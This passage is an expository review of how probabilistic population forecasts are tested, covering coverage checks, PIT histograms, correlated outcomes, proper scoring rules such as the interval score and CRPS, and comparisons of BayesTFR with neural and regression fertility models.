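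Raftery and Ševčíková (2023), in *Probabilistic population forecasting*, extended the UN's simulations to 2300 and asked a panel of demographers to review the results. Nater (2023), in *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, reports that the first version gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.66 to 2.23 for the world's TFR in 2300, and that the panel thought the lower end was too high because many countries were already below it. The panel was right to distrust the narrow range. A world average should vary less than a single country's rate, but it will hardly move if a simulation lets national errors cancel for nearly three centuries.

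Raftery and Ševčíková widened it, with the condition that the world's TFR would not fall below 1.2 or stay near that level for long. At 1.2, each generation is about 57 per cent as large as the one before, and after seven generations, or roughly two centuries, only 2 per cent of the population remains. They thought it at least plausible that people would act before then. The lower end of the forecast depends on this argument about how people would behave in a situation nobody has seen.

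| Year | Median world population |
|---|---|
| 2100 | 11.1 billion |
| 2200 | 10.4 billion |
| 2300 | 7.5 billion |

The 95 per cent interval for 2300 is 2.3 to 25.8 billion, an elevenfold range. It is this wide because differences in fertility compound. Over seven generations, a TFR of 1.8 reduces a population to about a third, and a TFR of 2.3 nearly doubles it. The forecast leaves out the effects of climate change, because Raftery and Ševčíková saw no consensus on their size. It also starts from the UN's 2019 edition, so its median for 2100 is 0.9 billion above the UN's latest central figure.

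*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) used these population trajectories in 10,000 simulations, each with its own path of economic growth, emissions, warming and damage. The mean estimate of the social cost was $185 per tonne of CO2, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $44 to $413. The US government was using an estimate of $51 at the time.

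Keeping the trajectories whole matters here because the weight given to distant harm depends on how rich people become. With Rennert and colleagues' settings, a dollar of damage in 2300 counts as 32 cents today if income per person grows by 0.17 per cent a year, and as less than a hundredth of a cent if it grows by 2.7 per cent. The population in 2300 therefore matters mostly in futures where the economy has stagnated, and averaging separate forecasts of population and income would miss this.

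However, the new population forecasts did little to raise the central estimate. Rennert and colleagues broke down the increase from $44, the figure from an older standard model, to $185. A lower discount rate accounted for 74 per cent of it and new damage estimates for 15 per cent. The new climate model, the new projections of population, income and emissions, and a change in the discounting method together accounted for the remaining 11 per cent.

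## How the intervals are checked

Of the two French forecasts compared earlier, the Uncertain Population of Europe project's has an 80 per cent interval 25.7 million people wide, and Costemalle's has one 6.9 million wide. Keilman treats both as looking about 46 years ahead. But *Bayesian Probabilistic Population Projections for France* (Costemalle, 2020) uses data up to 2013 and projects from 2014 to 2070, so the narrow interval reaches 56 years ahead, nine years further than the wide one. The two forecasts therefore disagree about uncertainty even more than the widths suggest.

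The narrow interval runs from 68.1 to 75.0 million. In June 2026 the French statistical office published *Population projections for 2070* (Blanpain, Pointet and Thélot, 2026), which gives a central figure of 65.9 million. The scenarios in the same release range from 61 to 71 million (Insee, 2026). The central figure is below the narrow interval and also below Costemalle's 95 per cent interval, which starts at 66.1 million. The comparable figure is lower still, because the new projections include the overseas departments, which Costemalle left out. This doesn't prove either interval wrong, because the new figure is itself a projection. The 2070 population won't be known for decades, so researchers test forecasting methods on past data.

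### Forecasting years that have already happened

In a hold-out test, the researcher fits the model only to data up to a past year, then forecasts the later years. Keilman describes an early test of the UN's method, which used data for 1950–1990 to forecast the populations of 159 countries for 1990–2010. The testers then counted the share of true figures that fell inside the intervals, called the empirical coverage. Forecasts are calibrated if the empirical coverage of their intervals agrees with the nominal coverage, which is the probability stated for each interval.

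A single starting year may be unrepresentative, as 1945 was for forecasts of the American population. In a rolling-origin test, the researcher therefore repeats the exercise from many starting years. Shang (2025), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts*, did this with Australian deaths by age from 1921 to 2020. The first run used the 80 years up to 2000 and forecast each of the next 20 years. The second added 2001 to the data, refitted the model and forecast the remaining 19 years, and so on to the end of the record. This gives 20 forecasts for one year ahead, 19 for two years ahead, and only one for 20 years ahead. With 111 ages in each forecast, the coverage h years ahead is

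coverage(h) = 1 − (misses above + misses below) / [(21 − h) × 111]

One year ahead, the denominator is 2,220. Twenty years ahead it is 111, and all 111 comparisons come from 2020.

Reporting outcomes above and below an interval separately helps show whether forecasts are too high or too low. An 80 per cent interval should have 10 per cent of outcomes above it and 10 per cent below. If 20 per cent are above and none are below, the coverage is exactly right but the forecasts are too low. The African test of BayesTFR came close to this, with 19 per cent above and none below.

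### The histogram of percentiles

Coverage tests only the two ends of an interval. To test the whole distribution, the researcher finds the percentile at which each outcome fell. If F is the cumulative predictive distribution and y is the outcome, this is

p = F(y)

Statisticians call p the probability integral transform, or PIT. In the UN's simulations, p is the share of a country's trajectories that lie below the figure later observed. If 1,500 of the 2,000 trajectories do, p is 0.75.

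When the stated distributions are correct, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its histogram is flat. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how to read other shapes. A U shape often means the distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

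The table gives the expected counts per 1,000 outcomes when all distributions are normal. The second forecaster's standard deviation is two-thirds of the true one, and the third's is one and a half times the true one. The fourth has the right standard deviation but puts the centre half a standard deviation too high.

| Forecaster | Lowest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest fifth | Below the 80% interval | Above it |
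|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Too narrow | 287 | 146 | 134 | 146 | 287 | 196 | 196 |
| Too wide | 103 | 249 | 296 | 249 | 103 | 27 | 27 |
| Too high | 366 | 231 | 177 | 136 | 90 | 217 | 37 |

The overconfident forecaster's 80 per cent intervals contain about 61 per cent of outcomes, and the cautious forecaster's contain about 95 per cent. The biased forecaster's intervals are too high, as the last two columns show, with nearly six times as many outcomes falling below them as above. They contain 75 per cent of outcomes, so judged by coverage alone they seem only slightly too narrow. Widening them would raise coverage to 80 per cent but leave the forecasts just as biased.

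A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which the outcome varied around a centre that changed from round to round. One forecaster knew the centre each time, while another ignored it and gave the same broad distribution in every round. Both histograms were flat, and the 90 per cent intervals held 90.0 and 90.7 per cent of outcomes, but the first forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29 and the second's 4.65. Similarly, a demographer could forecast next year's TFR for every country, from South Korea to Niger, with the distribution of TFRs across the world. The intervals would have the right coverage but would be too wide to be useful for any one country.

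Errors in different forecasts can also cancel. A third forecaster in the simulation gave each round at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts were always half a unit too high, another's were half a unit too low, and the third's had the right centre but were too wide. Too many outcomes fell in the tails of the first two students' forecasts and too few in the tails of the third's, so the combined histogram looked flat although every forecast was wrong. In the same way, intervals that are too narrow in Africa and too wide in Europe can look calibrated for the world. The remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each region, though each then rests on fewer outcomes.

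### How much a hundred outcomes are worth

Suppose that a test has 100 independent outcomes and the 80 per cent intervals are exactly right. The number of hits still varies by chance. The standard error of the coverage is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

so in about 95 per cent of such tests the coverage is between 72 and 88 per cent. A result of 74 per cent would be no reason to reject the model.

The outcomes of a demographic test are rarely independent, because a recession or a new contraceptive affects many countries at once. If the hits and misses of any two countries have a correlation of c, then n outcomes carry as much information about coverage as

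n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 outcomes are worth 100 / 10.9, or about 9.

| Outcomes in the test | 95% range of coverage if independent | Equivalent number if the correlation is 0.1 | 95% range of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62–98% | 6.9 | 50–100% |
| 100 | 72–88% | 9.2 | 54–100% |
| 200 | 74–86% | 9.6 | 55–100% |

(The ranges are approximate.)

Adding more countries hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent countries can never exceed 1/0.1 = 10. Any coverage from 55 to 100 per cent is consistent with a correct model, so the test provides little evidence about the model.

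Keilman argues that the populations of Africa's 56 countries on one date are not 56 separate pieces of evidence, so a tester cannot simply compare the share that fell inside their intervals with 80 per cent. The statisticians Alho and Spencer made this objection in a 2005 textbook, and Keilman applies it to the UN's tests.

The correlation between hits is much weaker than the correlation between errors, because a hit doesn't depend on the direction of the error. For normal errors, a correlation of about 0.4 produces a correlation of only 0.1 between hits. Fosdick and Raftery estimate that the correlation between fertility errors is 0.46 for neighbours in the same region and 0.11 for unrelated countries. An error correlation of 0.11 gives a correlation of less than 0.01 between hits, so 200 such countries would provide about as much information as 80 independent ones. The figure of 9 independent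 countries is therefore too low for a worldwide test of fertility forecasts, but about right for a cluster of neighbours.

Counting misses on only one side of the interval is less reliable, because correlated errors tend to go in the same direction across countries. With the same error correlation of 0.11, misses above the interval have a correlation of about 0.04, so 200 countries give about as much information as 22 independent ones. Even if the model is right, the share of outcomes above its 80 per cent intervals can easily be anywhere from zero to 23 per cent. A lopsided result may therefore reflect one worldwide surprise rather than a lasting bias in the model.

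Forecasts from successive years also overlap. Suppose a model needs 30 years of data, and the record covers 1950 to 2024. A rolling-origin test can check 20-year forecasts made in every year from 1980 to 2004, which makes 25 forecasts per country. But the forecasts made in 1990 and 1991 have 19 years in common, so an unexpected change in those years causes errors in both. At most two of the 25 forecast windows, such as 1980–2000 and 2000–2020, can be chosen without overlap. Gneiting and colleagues warn that such dependence often hinders formal tests of whether a histogram is flat.

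### Short tests of long forecasts

Most hold-out tests check forecasts 15 to 20 years ahead, while the UN's forecasts run to 2100. A longer test would leave less of the data since 1950 for fitting the model.

A short test can miss a serious fault, because the parameters that matter most for 2100 have the least effect on the years that anyone can check. In the earlier example of life expectancy, each five-year period had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 years, and the long-run gain per period had a standard deviation of 0.15. Suppose a forecaster states only half that standard deviation for the long-run gain. After 20 years the uncertainty about the gain is still a small part of the total, and the 80 per cent intervals contain 75 per cent of outcomes. Even 100 independent outcomes would not be enough to reliably distinguish 75 per cent from 80. After 90 years the same intervals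 contain only 65 per cent.

### Which outcome to compare with

Statistical offices revise population figures after first publishing them. The European project took France's population at the start of 2003 to be 59.635 million, the figure available in 2004, but the present estimate is 60.102 million. The forecast therefore started 467,000 people too low, and its narrow early intervals missed the revised figures. Keilman points out that such revisions are common, especially where there is no population register, and that forecasters should then treat the starting population as uncertain. Costemalle, working in 2017, had provisional data up to 2016 but used only the data up to 2013, because the later figures were still being revised every year.

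A hold-out test usually hides this problem. If a researcher today fits a model to data for 1950–1990, the figures include corrections from later censuses that no forecaster had in 1990. The model therefore starts from better data than a real forecast would have, and its intervals look better than they were likely to be in use. The modeller also knows what happened after 1990, and someone who knows that fertility recovered a little in parts of Europe around 2000 will probably choose equations that allow for it. A stricter test compares a forecast published years ago with what followed. When Keilman did this for probabilistic population forecasts in 2020, he knew of no earlier study that had.

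The tester also has to choose which estimate of migration to compare a forecast with, because the forecast could be accurate by one estimate and inaccurate by another. For 2003–2009, net migration to the Netherlands was 214,000 according to registered flows, but only 17,000 after corrections for errors in the registers. For France, the corrections raised the figure from 601,000 to 884,000.

### Width and coverage in one number

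A forecaster can reach any coverage by making the intervals wide enough, so researchers also have to check the width. Scognamiglio and Marino (2022), in *Backtesting stochastic mortality models by prediction interval-based metrics*, compare mortality models by coverage and average width, and prefer a model with higher coverage and narrower intervals. If one model has higher coverage but another has narrower intervals, the researcher needs a rule for weighing coverage against width. Coverage also doesn't measure how far outside the interval an outcome falls.

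A scoring rule solves both problems by giving each forecast a grade that depends on the distribution or interval and on the outcome. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

The distance is zero when the observed value falls inside the interval, and a lower score is better. For an 80 per cent interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance adds 10 times as much to the score as a unit of width.

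Suppose a country's TFR turns out to be 1.3. One forecaster gave an 80 per cent interval of 1.4 to 1.8, and another gave 1.2 to 2.0.

| Interval | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.4 |
| 1.2 to 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The wide interval scores better here. If the TFR had been 1.5, both intervals would have contained it and the narrow one would have scored better, with 0.4 against 0.8. The narrow interval can score better even when the TFR falls outside it, as long as it misses by less than 0.04.

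The factor 2/α comes from the same reasoning as the number of school places. Suppose a forecaster lowers the bottom of an 80 per cent interval by 0.01. This always adds 0.01 to the score, but also subtracts 0.10 if the outcome lies below the interval. The change lowers the expected score if the chance of such an outcome is more than 1 in 10. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score by putting the lower end at the 10th percentile and, by the same argument, the upper end at the 90th.

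Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show how much the score adds to checks of coverage and average width. They simulated a series whose volatility changed at every step and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95 per cent interval.

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
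| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| The narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third kind does best on coverage and average width, but its intervals shrink to a single point at the steps where the outcome is most uncertain, and the misses there are large. The interval score ranks the true distribution first. The demographic equivalent would be a set of intervals that are too narrow for Niger, where fertility is hard to forecast, but keep their overall coverage by covering nearly every outcome in Norway.

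The score also penalizes Costemalle's narrow interval if the outcome falls outside it. If France's population in 2070 were 65.9 million, the interval would miss by 2.2 million and score 6.9 + 10 × 2.2 = 28.9. An interval as wide as the European project's would score 25.7 if it contained the outcome. If the outcome were between 68.1 and 75.0 million, the narrow interval would score 6.9, which is much better.

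### Scores for a whole distribution

An interval score ignores everything between the two ends. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the full predictive distribution F. For an outcome y it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 0 for values z below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. This is the cumulative distribution that a forecaster with perfect foresight would have given, so the score measures the gap between that distribution and the actual forecast. An equivalent form is easier to use with simulations:

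CRPS = (average distance of the trajectories from the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two randomly drawn trajectories)

If four trajectories give TFRs of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 and the outcome is 1.3, their distances from the outcome are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.25. The average distance between two random draws from the four trajectories, which may be the same trajectory, is also 0.25. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 children per woman.

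For a point projection, all trajectories are the same, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. A point projection of 1.5, the mean of the four, would have scored 0.2. The CRPS therefore puts the UN's old medium variant and its new distributions on the same scale. It also gives different scores to the forecasters whose histograms Gneiting and colleagues found equally flat. The one who knew the centre scored 0.56 on average, the one with the three students 0.61, and the one who always gave the same distribution 0.78.

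If a forecaster has published only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is an option:

DSS = ln σ² + (μ − y)² / σ²

The first term favours a small standard deviation σ, and the second rises steeply when the error is large compared with σ. For a given error, the score is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. To use this score for forecasts published only as intervals, Keilman assumed a normal distribution and divided the width of each 80 per cent interval by 2.564 to get σ.

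The table compares the scores of three normal distributions, all with a mean of 1.6, when the outcome is 1.3. The last column gives the variance-based score σ² + (μ − y)², which is also from Keilman's paper.

| Stated standard deviation | Interval score (80%) | CRPS | Dawid–Sebastiani | Variance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 0.24 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.18 | −1.41 | 0.18 |
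| 0.9 | 2.31 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The interval score and the CRPS penalize a standard deviation three times too small about as much as one three times too large, but the Dawid–Sebastiani score penalizes the overconfident forecast far more. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes the same contrast, and adds that the Dawid–Sebastiani score is sensitive to outliers while the CRPS is stable. If the outcome had been 1.0 instead of 1.3, the first forecast's CRPS would have risen from 0.24 to 0.54, and its Dawid–Sebastiani score from 4.4 to 31.4. The error in France's jump-off population similarly raised the European forecast's Dawid–Sebastiani score for 2005 to 49.6. The score fell to 5.2 when Keilman moved the intervals up by the missing 467,000 people.

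The average of suitably weighted interval scores approaches the CRPS as more intervals are included, at evenly spaced probability levels. A set of published intervals is therefore almost as useful for scoring as the full simulations.

### Proper scores

The variance-based score in the last column is lowest, and therefore best, for the forecast with the smallest standard deviation, even though the outcome was three of those standard deviations from the mean. The score is flawed because it rewards forecasters for understating their uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the TFR will have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If they state that mean and a standard deviation of σ, their expected score is σ² + 0.04. Stating the 0.2 they believe gives 0.08, while publishing a point projection, which has a σ of 0, gives 0.04.

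A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to gain by such a misstatement. Write S(F, y) for the score of forecast F when the outcome is y, with lower scores better. If the outcomes really come from the distribution G, the rule is proper when

expected S(G, y) ≤ expected S(F, y) for every forecast F

A score is strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if F is the same as G. Some statisticians reverse the sign so that higher scores are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that in most recent work, as here, lower scores are better.

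The interval score is proper, as the argument about moving its ends suggests. The CRPS is strictly proper for any distribution with a finite mean. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly so, according to *Building Trees for Probabilistic Prediction via Scoring Rules* (2024). It uses only the forecast's mean and standard deviation, so a symmetric forecast and a skewed one that share both get the same score. For a country like Burkina Faso, whose population forecast has a long upper tail, the score doesn't reflect the skew, which a planner would want to know about.

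Gneiting and Raftery give an example from weather forecasting in which the choice of score decided the result. They had 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, and the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread. They multiplied the spread by various factors and looked for the one with the best score. Under four proper scores, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, all of which widened the distributions. Under two improper scores, which simply rewarded a high probability at or near the outcome, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts far narrower.

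Population forecasters sometimes use improper scores too. Keilman uses the variance-based score, which Gneiting and Raftery list as improper. Keilman also modified the interval score, because the original gives the same score to a 67 per cent interval and an 80 per cent interval with the same ends when both contain the outcome. The modified version multiplies the width by α and adds a penalty of β for each unit by which the interval misses the outcome. With β = 2 it equals the interval score times α, and remains proper for intervals of a given nominal coverage. But Keilman sets β equal to α, so a unit of a miss is penalised no more than a unit of width. Widening the interval then never improves the score, since it always adds width and only sometimes reduces a miss, and the best interval is a single point. Keilman observes that neither the variance-based score nor the modified interval score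 penalises forecasts whose variance is too small, which makes them poor tools for deciding which of two French forecasters was overconfident.

### Comparing scores

A score means little on its own because some forecasts are harder than others. A CRPS of 0.18 children per woman could be excellent for a 40-year forecast of Nigeria's TFR and poor for next year's TFR in Sweden. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing methods on the same set of forecasts, since otherwise the method tested on the easier cases looks better.

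Scores for populations are also measured in people, so a large country gets a worse score than a small one for the same relative error. Keilman divides the CRPS and the interval scores by the expected population, μ. An error of 500,000 people in a country of 60 million then counts the same as one of 50,000 in a country of 6 million. For the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which contains a logarithm, the equivalent step is to subtract 2 ln μ.

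Another approach is a skill score, which measures the improvement over a simple reference forecast. If a perfect forecast would score zero, the skill is

1 − (score of the forecast) / (score of the reference)

In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster who knew the centre had a skill of 1 − 0.56/0.78 = 28 per cent relative to the one who always gave the same distribution. A demographer could use a forecast of constant fertility as the reference, with intervals based on its past errors. Skill scores are easy to explain, but most are improper even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters could sometimes raise their expected skill by giving a forecast they do not believe. For one kind of skill score, used for yes-or-no events, the possible gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but demography has few independent forecasts.

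## What the tests have found

The demographers who built the UN's models ran the first tests of them by forecasting years that had already passed. Rival forecasters have since tested the fertility model, and a few forecasts published around 2000 are now old enough to compare with the actual populations.

### Fertility from 1980 and from 1995

Alkema and colleagues fitted BayesTFR to the UN's fertility estimates for 1950–1980 and forecast the next six five-year periods. They then repeated the test with data up to 1995, forecasting three periods. They left out countries where fertility had not yet begun to fall. Their table gives the share of outcomes above and below each interval, and the coverage is the remaining share.

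| Outcome period | Inside 80% interval | Below it | Above it | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data up to 1980** | | | | |
| 1980–1985 | 78% | 11% | 11% | 94% |
| 1985–1990 | 79% | 10% | 11% | 92% |
| 1990–1995 | 78% | 14% | 8% | 89% |
| 1995–2000 | 72% | 21% | 7% | 87% |
| 2000–2005 | 72% | 21% | 7% | 91% |
| 2005–2010 | 78% | 15% | 7% | 94% |
| **Data up to 1995** | | | | |
| 1995–2000 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 90% |
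| 2000–2005 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 93% |
| 2005–2010 | 84% | 11% | 5% | 95% |

On average, the 80 per cent intervals contained 76 per cent of outcomes in the first test and 79 per cent in the second, and the 95 per cent intervals contained 91 and 93 per cent. Alkema and colleagues call this "reasonably well calibrated", which is fair, though nearly all the figures are slightly too low. The lowest figure for the 80 per cent intervals, 72 per cent, is a little under two standard errors below 80 if about 200 countries provide as much information as 80 independent ones.

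From 1995 onwards, two to five times as many outcomes fell below the 80 per cent intervals as above them, whether the forecast started in 1980 or in 1995. If the model simply became less accurate further ahead, the forecasts from 1995 should have been balanced at first, so an unexpected change that affected both sets of forecasts is a better explanation. Ciganda and colleagues note that fertility fell below 1.3 children per woman in much of southern, central and eastern Europe during the 1990s and rose again in most of those countries in the following decade, which would explain why the balance improved in 2005–2010. Because the two tests share these outcomes, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

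Alkema and colleagues also point out that the outcomes they test against are UN estimates, which contain errors, so their intervals describe future UN estimates rather than true fertility. In Liu and Raftery's hold-out test, the model that treats past estimates as exact produced intervals that contained somewhat less than the stated share of outcomes. Allowing for errors in those estimates brought the coverage close to the stated level.

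### Life expectancy over ten years

Raftery and colleagues fitted their life expectancy model to data on men in 158 countries up to 1995 and forecast the next two five-year periods, which gave 316 outcomes.

| Stated probability | Share of outcomes inside | Average distance from centre to end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.0% | 1.66 years |
| 90% | 89.2% | 2.13 years |
| 95% | 92.1% | 2.54 years |

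The 80 per cent intervals were a little too wide and the 95 per cent intervals too narrow. About 25 outcomes fell outside the 95 per cent intervals, when about 16 were expected. This pattern is typical of errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution, where most forecasts are close but a few are badly wrong. It does not harm plans for ordinary variation, but plans for the worst case in 40 should allow for a larger error than the 95 per cent interval does.

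The central forecasts also improved, missing by 1.07 years on average. A UN analyst who repeated the exercise with the old method, choosing one of five preset curves for each country from data up to 1995, missed by 1.86 years.

Latvia was the hardest to forecast of the three countries that Raftery and colleagues examined closely, because male life expectancy there had just fallen by almost four years. The model's 80 per cent interval for 1995–2000 was 61.1 to 64.4 years, which allowed for either a further decline or a recovery, and the actual figure fell within it.

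The main test left out countries with generalised HIV epidemics. When Raftery and colleagues added 21 countries where fewer than 4 per cent of people were infected, the 80 per cent intervals contained 84 per cent of the observed values and were about a tenth wider. The test covers only men, and its ten-year span is too short to check the long-run pace of gains.

### Whole populations

In 2012 Raftery and other developers tested the complete method, from simulated rates to population totals, in a hold-out test on 159 countries for 1990–2010. Keilman criticised this test for treating countries as independent evidence. Raftery and colleagues describe the intervals for population, fertility and life expectancy as "reasonably well calibrated", and Keilman reports that their coverage was close to the stated 80 and 95 per cent.

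The 159 countries had just under 90 per cent of the world's people, but they were easier to forecast than the rest, because the developers excluded 38 countries with generalised HIV epidemics and 30 places with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants.

*Probabilistic Population Projections for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (2016) tests an extended method on 40 countries with such epidemics, using data up to 2010 to forecast 2010–2015. The intervals for death rates by age held slightly less than the stated share of outcomes, while those for total population held far more. For total population, the 80 per cent intervals held the outcomes for 97 per cent of the countries, all except Swaziland, and the 95 per cent intervals held all 40.

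If the 40 outcomes were independent and the intervals correct, the chance of one miss or none would be about 1 in 700. The intervals for total population were therefore probably too wide. But the test may also have been too easy. Many of these countries hold a census only once a decade or less often, and where there had been none since 2010, the UN's figure for 2015 was close to a projection. With independent counts, there might have been more misses.

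### BayesTFR against a neural network

Developers choose the equations of their own models and the tests they report, so a test by rivals is stronger evidence. Ciganda and colleagues compared BayesTFR with four other models on the fertility of 144 populations. Each model forecast 15 years ahead from 1995, 2000 and 2006, using only data up to the starting year. The test used the census, survey and register estimates that the UN starts from, rather than the series it reconstructs from them, along with recent figures from national statistical offices.

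The researchers' main model, NeuralTFR, is a small recurrent neural network. It reads twelve consecutive years of a country's fertility and updates a memory of 16 numbers after each year. Starting from that memory, a second part of the network forecasts the 2.5th, 10th, 50th, 90th and 97.5th percentiles for each future year, feeding each median forecast into the next step. In training, an outcome above the forecast 90th percentile is penalized nine times as heavily per unit of distance as an outcome below it. The average penalty is smallest when the forecast is the true 90th percentile, which is also the level a planner with costs in that ratio should choose. The network learns from all countries together, without their names. It does not divide fertility change into phases or assume a long-run level of fertility.

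To find out what the network had learned, Ciganda and colleagues replaced each country's twelve-year history with a flat line at its latest value. The average loss rose by only 2.3 per cent, so the forecasts depended mostly on the current level of fertility, and a much simpler model should do nearly as well. They then built a regression that uses only the current level and the three latest yearly changes. Its curves are made of straight segments, so the effect of the current level can differ between a TFR of 1.2 and one of 4.

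They also tested a linear version of this regression and a simple continuation of each country's recent trend. The typical error in the table is the gap between the forecast and the outcome as a percentage of their average. The last two columns show, in births per woman, how much worse each model's interval score was than NeuralTFR's.

| Model | Typical error | Extra score, 80% intervals | Extra score, 95% intervals |
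|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTFR | 8.4% | – | – |
| Spline regression | 8.3% | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| BayesTFR | 9.0% | 0.057 | 0.071 |
| Linear regression | 9.7% | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| Recent trend continued | 12.6% | 0.432 | 0.668 |

BayesTFR did well overall. Its central forecasts were about as accurate as the network's, with a difference so small that it could easily be chance, but its interval scores were 6 to 7 per cent worse. Its 80 and 95 per cent intervals had pooled coverage close to the stated levels. The version tested differed slightly from the UN's current model, because Ciganda and colleagues used the software's default settings and treated past fertility as known exactly.

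### What the average concealed

The results varied with countries' fertility at the start of each forecast. Among countries that started between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, 19.6 per cent of outcomes fell below BayesTFR's 80 per cent intervals, compared with the expected 10 per cent. In the last five years of the forecasts, the intervals contained only about 63 per cent of outcomes. They were narrower than the neural and spline models' intervals and scored worse.

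Simple arithmetic explains how the average could still look right. The test has 432 forecasts, one for each population and starting year, and 140 of them started in this range. Suppose that the intervals were exactly right for the other 292. Coverage in the last five years would then be

(292 × 80 + 140 × 63) / 432 = 74.5 per cent

Including the earlier years makes the shortfall look even smaller. If coverage in the first ten years was 82 per cent, the average over all 15 would be 79.5 per cent, and that figure alone would give no reason to suspect a fault.

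Averaging also hid errors in opposite directions. BayesTFR's median forecasts were on average 0.09 children per woman too low where fertility started at replacement level or above. Where it started below 1.5, they were 0.08 too high, and 0.12 too high in the last five years.

The misses between 1.5 and 2.1 are probably due to the recovery that BayesTFR forecasts after the fertility transition. In the countries tested, fertility rose on average over 15 years if it started below about 1.5 and fell if it started above that. BayesTFR forecast a rise below 1.66 and a fall above it, so for a country at 1.6 it forecast a slight increase when a decline was more usual. The turning point was 1.42 in the neural model and 1.53 in the spline.

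The 19.6 per cent could be due to chance, but the misplaced turning point makes that less convincing because it gives a reason to expect misses of this kind in this range. If the errors of the group's 69 populations are as closely related as Fosdick and Raftery estimated for unconnected countries, the group gives about as much information on one-sided misses as 18 or 19 independent populations. A correct model would then have at least 19.6 per cent of outcomes below the interval roughly one time in ten. The three forecast periods also overlap. One example of the misses that the turning point would lead us to expect is the faster fall in the United States after 2006. The neural model forecast more of that decline than BayesTFR did, but still too little.

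The UN has since added an allowance for errors in past data, but it would probably not fix this problem. It mostly widens the intervals for countries that rely on surveys, and many low-fertility countries have good birth registration.

### Where every model failed

Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea all had a TFR below 1.2 when the 2006 forecasts began. BayesTFR, the neural network and the spline forecast a rise in all four, but fertility fell in each, dropping below one child per woman in South Korea. The models' data on very low fertility came mainly from Europe, where fertility had recovered as women stopped postponing births. Ciganda and colleagues note that in these four places people were marrying later or not at all and, unlike in much of Europe, few had children outside marriage. Past fertility rates alone do not distinguish this situation from Europe's.

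In Romania, where fertility recovered strongly, the neural and spline models made the opposite error and forecast too small a rise. BayesTFR came closer there, and it also did better in Germany and Slovenia. In Kazakhstan a recovery was under way when the forecast began, but every model forecast a decline except the continued trend.

The test would have favoured BayesTFR's forecasts of recovering fertility less if it had ended a few years later. Several of the recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, the final years of the forecasts from 2000 and 2006, so the test measured the models against fertility near its peak. In 60 of the forecasts that started below 1.5, fertility was higher 15 years later. By the latest data, it had fallen from that higher level in 51 of them, and in 31 it was below its starting level.

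A weakness of the spline model is that its coverage depends on a penalty, which Ciganda and colleagues added to keep the curves for neighbouring forecast years similar. Among countries that started below 1.5, the model's 80 per cent intervals contained 79.6 per cent of outcomes in the last five years with the penalty, and 61.8 per cent without it. They set the penalty's strength using data from before each forecast, which is the right procedure, but they designed the regression after seeing how the neural network had performed on the test years, so the test is not entirely fair to BayesTFR.

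Good average coverage can also hide large differences between countries. The neural network's 95 per cent intervals contained every outcome in 57 per cent of the populations, but fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes in 6 per cent of the populations. Some of this variation is inevitable, because a forecast that is wrong in one year is usually still wrong in the next.

### Forecasts published before the event

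The tests described so far use past data that the modellers could already see. Keilman instead compared forecasts that demographers had published years earlier with populations up to 2019. For Norway, he used the forecast that he, Pham and Hetland had made from the population of 1996 and the Uncertain Population of Europe project's forecast, which started from 2003. The European project also supplied forecasts for the Netherlands and France, and Statistics Netherlands had published its own from 2000.

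Both Norwegian forecasts were too low from about 2005. The European Union had admitted eight central and eastern European countries in 2004, and far more workers came to Norway from Poland and the Baltic states than expected.

Keilman gives each forecast an interval score and a modified interval score, both as a fraction of the expected population. The two scores together are enough to calculate how wide the interval was and how far outside it the outcome fell. For the European project's forecast of Norway in 2018, the scores are 0.022 and 0.513. As a share of the expected population, the interval was therefore about 6.5 per cent wide and the outcome lay 4.5 per cent beyond its end. The table gives the same calculation for the other forecasts.

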